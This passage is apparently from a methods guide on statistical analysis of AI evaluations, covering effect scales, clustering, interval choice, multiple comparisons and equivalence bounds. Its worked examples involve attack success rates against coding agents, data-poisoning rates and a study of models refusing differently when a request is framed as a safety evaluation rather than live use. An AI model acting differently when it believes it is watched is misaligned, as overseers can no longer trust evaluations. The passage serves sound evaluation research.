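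A reversal of direction does not depend on the scale. If a prompt raises the success rate on one model and lowers it on another, the odds move the same way as the rates, so both scales show an interaction. For example, the detailed prompt for radiology summaries made some models more faithful and others less.

The product term in a logistic regression tests for an interaction in odds ratios. A company that wants to know where a new attack would cause the most additional harm needs to compare effects in percentage points, which the product term's p-value does not provide.

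### Average marginal effects

Analysts can fit a logistic regression and still report percentage points. For every run in the data, they use the fitted equation to predict the probability of success with the factor at one level and again at the other, leaving everything else about the run unchanged. The average of the differences is the average marginal effect:

$$\mathrm{AME} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat p(A=1, x_i) - \hat p(A=0, x_i)\big]$$

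where $x_i$ stands for the other factors in run $i$. For the terse prompts, an odds ratio of 0.71 gives these predictions:

| Task | Baseline prompt | Terse prompt (predicted) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 42.8% | −8.5 points |
| Set up the project | 28.7% | 22.2% | −6.5 points |
| Add a feature | 14.2% | 10.5% | −3.7 points |
| Fix a bug | 9.3% | 6.8% | −2.5 points |

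The average is −5.3 points, the same as the difference between the observed rates of 25.8% and 20.5%. The two figures are always equal in a balanced experiment, where every style appears with every task equally often, so subtracting the observed rates would have been enough.

The regression is more useful when the reader's mix of tasks differs from the experiment's, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that the odds ratio is the same for every task. If 70% of a company's requests are for bug fixes and 10% are for each of the other tasks, the regression predicts that terse prompts will reduce the success rate by 3.6 percentage points. The observed rates for each task, which don't depend on that assumption, give a reduction of only 1.2 points, because terse prompts did not lower the success rate for bug fixes at all.

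A paper should also report the quantity it sets out to estimate. An and colleagues name average marginal effects as their main estimands, but they fit a logistic regression with −1/+1 coding, whose coefficients are in log-odds. With this coding, a coefficient of 0.2 means an odds ratio of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, between a factor's two levels. That would raise an accuracy of 50% to 60%, but an accuracy of 90% only to 93%. Since they ran every combination of factor levels on the same questions, they could have estimated each effect by subtracting the average accuracy at one level from the average at the other.

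Some researchers standardise coefficients, hoping to make different factors comparable. They multiply the coefficient by the standard deviation of the factor, and often divide it by the standard deviation of the outcome. When researchers assign the factor's values, they also choose its standard deviation. Suppose two studies find the same slope, 10 points of attack success for each tenfold increase in the poison rate. One study divides its runs equally between rates of 0.1% and 1%, and the other between 0.01% and 10%. The effect of one standard deviation is 5 points in the first study and 15 in the second, so the poison rate looks three times as important in the second.

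Dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome causes a similar problem. If analysts average ten replies to each question first, the standard deviation shrinks and the standardised effect grows, even though the prompt's effect is unchanged. Analysts can compare factors better by choosing a realistic change in each and reporting how much it changes the rate.

### What counts as an independent observation

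The experimental unit is the smallest thing to which researchers independently apply a factor level. If the factor is a training method, the unit is a training run. Sending thousands of prompts to one trained model measures that model precisely but gives no information about how much models trained in the same way differ.

Suppose that attack success varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points because of random starting weights and data order. Researchers train one model with each of two methods and send 10,000 prompts to each model. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between the models is 1.4 points if only prompt sampling is counted. But even if the methods are equally good, that difference has a standard deviation of 14 points, so a test that ignores variation between training runs is very likely to give a highly significant result.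 If the researchers instead trained ten models per method and sent 1,000 prompts to each, the standard error would fall from 14 points to 4.5 with the same total number of prompts.

Different claims need different kinds of repetition:

| Source of variation | What researchers have to repeat | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in replies | The same prompt | How reliably this model behaves on this prompt |
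| Test items | Questions, images or repositories | The effect on other items of the same kind |
| Wording | Several phrasings of one prompt style | The effect of the style |
| Training seed | Whole training runs | The effect of a training method |
| Model and family | Models from several developers | The effect on models in general |
| Judge | Labels from another judge or from people | Whether the outcome itself changed |

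Even variation between repeated runs can matter. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's web interface with OpenAI's API, with and without web search. They asked each of 401 questions three times in each of the four conditions. In some conditions, the three answers disagreed for as many as 21% of the questions.

The sources of variation are often nested. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluation data as repeats within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. Researchers commonly average over the lower levels before the analysis, which discards information about how much the results vary at those levels.

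### How much clustering costs

For a simple rate, a short formula gives the cost of repeated observations on the same item. If each item contributes $m$ runs and two runs on the same item have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than the usual formula suggests by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

The correlation $r$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs.

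Zhu and colleagues tested each task in about 480 runs on 20 repositories, or 24 runs per repository. Their interval of 41.1% to 50.0% for running tests treats all the runs as independent. If the correlation $r$ between outcomes on the same repository is 0.1, a value assumed here for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3. The 480 runs are then equivalent to about 145 independent runs, and the margin of error grows from about 4.5 to 8 percentage points. With $r$ = 0.3, they are equivalent to about 61 independent runs, and the margin is 12.5 points.

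More runs on the same repositories would hardly help. With 20 repositories and $r$ = 0.1, the effective number of runs cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200, however many runs each repository gets. Spreading 480 runs over 96 repositories, with five runs each, would give about 343 effective runs for a similar amount of computing, although finding and preparing the additional repositories takes work.

The wider interval is right for a claim about repositories in general, if these 20 resemble a random sample of them. The narrower interval is good enough for a claim about these 20 repositories only, because the differences between them are then part of the estimand.

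### Factors that vary within every item

Applying the design effect to every comparison would be a mistake. Zhu and colleagues tried each prompt style on every repository, so a repository that is easy to attack raises the success rate for all the styles, and its difficulty cancels when an analyst subtracts one style's rate from another's. What matters is how much the *effect* of the style varies between repositories. If the effect has a standard deviation of $\tau$ across $J$ repositories, and each repository has $m$ runs per style with a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average effect is

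$$\frac{1}{J}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

For the comparison of terse and baseline prompts, $J$ is 20, $m$ is 24 and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.18. If the effect is the same everywhere, the margin of error is about 5.3 points. If the effect varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is 6.9 points, and if the standard deviation is 20 points, the margin is 10.3. Since the estimated effect is 5.3 points, the conclusion depends on this standard deviation, which the paper does not report.

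Clustering reduces the effective sample size most when a factor is constant within each item. The same benchmark has five repositories in each of four programming languages, so a comparison of languages would have 480 runs per language but only five independent repositories. With 96 runs per repository and $r$ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.5, which leaves about 46 effective runs per language.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

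A multilevel regression estimates these kinds of variation from the data. For a factor $A$ and repository $j$, it could be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_j + (\beta_1 + v_j)A$$

The random intercept $u_j$ allows some repositories to be easier to attack than others, and the random slope $v_j$ allows the effect of the factor to differ between repositories. The regression treats both as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates their widths.

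A regression with only random intercepts assumes that the odds ratio is the same for every item. If the ratio varies, the interval for $\beta_1$ is too narrow for a claim about new items. Encarnación and colleagues describe a random intercept for each question but no random slopes, so their intervals account for differences in question difficulty but not for the web interface helping on some questions and hurting on others. Järviniemi and colleagues also hold the factor effects constant across environments when they pool them. With more than 600,000 runs, their intervals can be very narrow, but they have only 11 environments to generalise from.

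The regression also improves the estimates for single items by pulling the noisy ones towards the average. Luettgau and colleagues call this partial pooling and recommend it especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points.

Adding random intercepts also changes the meaning of the odds ratio. The coefficient then compares the two conditions on the same item, whereas an ordinary logistic regression compares the average rates over all items. If item difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of 2 for each item corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 1.6 for the average rates. The effect may therefore be the same in a paper that reports 2 from a model with random intercepts and a paper that reports 1.6 from an ordinary logistic regression.

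### Too few clusters

The main alternative to a multilevel regression is an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors. These allow any pattern of correlation within an item and estimate the uncertainty from how much the results vary between items. With few items, that estimate is unreliable and tends to be too small.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether the framing of a request changed how often a model refused it. They presented the same requests as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. Each model gave 840 replies, but to only 20 items. One model gave 48 harmful replies, 29 of them to a single item.

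The researchers considered 20 items borderline for clustered standard errors, so they based their main results on a paired test with one difference per item. As a check, they repeatedly resampled whole items (the cluster bootstrap). In the test of whether safety training changed the framing's effect on refusals, the p-value was 0.050 with clustered standard errors and 0.062 with the bootstrap. For harmful replies, the bootstrap p-value was 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction. The researchers attributed the high p-value to a known problem with standard errors for rare events.

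Burnat and Davidson also decided against a multilevel regression as their main analysis, because 20 items provide little information about how much items vary. Luettgau and colleagues claim that such regressions remain stable with little data, but they use Bayesian methods, which supplement the data with a prior assumption about this variation. The estimates are stable partly because of the prior, so authors with few items should state it and show the results under another reasonable prior.

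### Choosing an interval

Researchers can check a method for calculating 95% intervals by simulating many datasets with a known true value and measuring the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain that value. The usual 95% interval for a success rate extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve.

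In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations and found that this interval is too narrow. Its coverage was 92.5% with 100 questions. Arawjo ran similar tests to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for one success rate.

| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst single case |
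|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |

The first two methods do worst when the true rate is near 0 or 100%. With a true rate of 2%, about 82% of samples of ten items contain no successes. The estimated standard error is then zero, so both intervals shrink to a single point at 0%. This matters for robustness studies because attacks often fail or succeed almost every time. If an attack fails in all of 20 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%, which describes the uncertainty better than "0% ± 0".

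In both studies, intervals based on the central limit theorem or the bootstrap performed poorly on small samples, and the Wilson interval and simple Bayesian intervals worked well. The studies' figures for 100 items differ slightly, probably because Arawjo simulated more rates close to 0 and 100%. On samples of 100 items from real benchmarks, the usual interval had 94.9% coverage. Neither study gives a fixed sample size at which the usual interval becomes safe, and Bowyer and colleagues argue that there is none.

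For comparing two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, while Arawjo prefers a simple adjusted interval by Bonett and Price because its worst-case coverage was better (91.7% against 89.0%). The practical difference is small. Both methods had an average coverage above 95% at every sample size, and the Bayesian one detected real differences slightly more often (24% against 20%). Chance could also explain some of the gap in worst-case coverage, because each worst case is the lowest of many simulated values, each based on 300 datasets.

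Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions come in clusters, such as several about the same text, only a Bayesian method with a multilevel structure had the right coverage at all sample sizes, while clustered standard errors did not. However, they generated the data from the same distributions that the Bayesian method assumes, so good coverage was almost guaranteed. In further simulations with other distributions of the true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones, which is a reassuring but weaker result.

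Another disagreement concerns how to compare two intervals. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises researchers to declare a difference only when the intervals do not overlap, and Luettgau and colleagues give the same rule. Arawjo objects, correctly, that overlapping error bars do not show whether two results differ. For two independent estimates with the same standard error $s$, the 95% intervals stop overlapping when the difference reaches 3.92$s$, but a difference of 2.77$s$ is already significant at the 5% level. The overlap rule therefore tests at about the 0.6% level. It is even stricter for paired data, because the separate intervals include variation in shared difficulty, which cancels in the difference. An interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

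### Many comparisons and advance plans

A study that tests 12 factors with no effect has a 46% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05, if the tests are independent. The number of comparisons can grow quickly. In Arawjo's example, eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations, which gives 780 pairs to compare.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it is too cautious when the comparisons share the same items, because their errors then tend to occur together. More refined methods gain little. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, tests with the Bonferroni correction correctly separated the best condition from all the others in 21.0% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the methods he recommends, by Shaffer and by Romano and Wolf. Declaring fewer comparisons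 in advance would usually help more than a better correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to limit the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/$k$, the next with 2 × 0.05/$k$ and so on, where $k$ is the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.20, it accepts the first three results, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

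Encarnación and colleagues show how to report multiple tests. They list the tests in the main family, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to those, and report uncorrected p-values for the rest, which they label exploratory.

Partial pooling in a multilevel Bayesian regression protects against overestimates from multiple comparisons, but only for effects that the regression treats as draws from a common distribution. If 12 factors each have a separate coefficient with a wide prior, the largest estimate is still likely to be too large. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel Bayesian regression needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the parameters at once, but an ordinary regression does that too.

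Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from choosing the scale, unit or family of tests to suit the results, but it doesn't make a loosely worded hypothesis precise. Burnat and Davidson preregistered the prediction that evaluation and deployment framing would differ on at least one of two outcomes. For their main model, the p-values were 0.141 for refusals and 0.024 for harmful replies. Because a difference on either outcome would confirm the prediction, the p-values need to be corrected for two tests, which raises the second to 0.048.

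A plan should also include the sample size. Burnat and Davidson estimated from their pilot data that four of their comparisons would need between 103 and 884 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They plan to use 480 items in the full study, so they said in advance that they would either add items for the comparison that needs the most or treat its result as only suggestive.

### Claims of no effect

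To support a claim that a factor has no effect, researchers first have to state the smallest effect that would matter, which gives a lower and an upper equivalence bound. If the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between the bounds, they can reject, at the 5% level, any effect large enough to matter. The interval is 90% and not 95% because the method amounts to two one-sided tests, one against each bound, each at the 5% level.

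In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, prompts with typing errors had a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 25.8% for the baseline. The p-value of 0.811 does not establish that the two styles are equivalent. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 5 points, even if all the runs are independent. The styles are therefore equivalent within bounds of ±6 points, but the experiment is inconclusive for bounds of ±3 points. If the true difference were zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points would take about 3,700 independent runs per style instead of 480.

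Researchers should choose the bounds based on how the result will be used, not on the data. A company with 10,000 sessions a month might decide that 100 more successful attacks would be serious, and so set bounds of ±1 percentage point. The scale also matters, because bounds of 0.8 and 1.25 for an odds ratio allow a rate of 50% to move by almost 6 percentage points, but a rate of 2% by only half a point.

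Overlap between two intervals does not establish that the underlying parameters are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues count full overlap as evidence of equivalence. But if two models each fail on 10 of 20 items, their Wilson intervals are identical, from 30% to 70%, and their true failure rates could still differ by almost 30 percentage points.

Bayesian methods can express the same idea as a probability. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analyses results from many datasets together and calculates the probability that two classifiers are practically equivalent. This probability is easier to interpret than a pair of tests, but calculating it still requires deciding how small a difference must be to count as negligible.

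### A reporting template

The entries in the last column use the terse prompts as an example.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The contrast, the population and the weights | Terse minus baseline prompts, four tasks weighted equally, for repositories like these 20 |
| Type of factor | Assigned or observed | Assigned; both styles tried on every repository and task |
| Rates | The rate and number of runs in each condition | 25.8% and 20.5%, about 480 runs each |
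| Effect size | Percentage points, and the odds ratio if the analysis uses it | −5.3 points; odds ratio 0.71 |
| Independent units | Their number, and how the analysis groups the runs | 20 repositories with 24 runs per style |
| Interval | The method and the variation it includes | 95%, from one difference per repository |
| Variation in the effect | Its standard deviation between units | Between repositories and between tasks |
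| Comparisons | The planned number and the correction | Three styles against the baseline, Bonferroni |
| Negligible effects | Equivalence bounds and the reason for them | ±3 points, chosen before the experiment |

Zhu and colleagues write that the terse style "significantly reduces ASR relative to the baseline", and give the odds ratio, its interval and a p-value of 0.036. With the published figures, a fuller version would be:

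Across 20 repositories and four equally weighted tasks, the attack success rate was 25.8% with the baseline prompts and 20.5% with terse ones, a drop of 5.3 percentage points (odds ratio 0.71). The 95% interval for the drop is about 0 to 11 points, assuming the effect is the same in every repository, and p = 0.11 after correction for three comparisons. Terse prompts may therefore lower the risk substantially or hardly at all.
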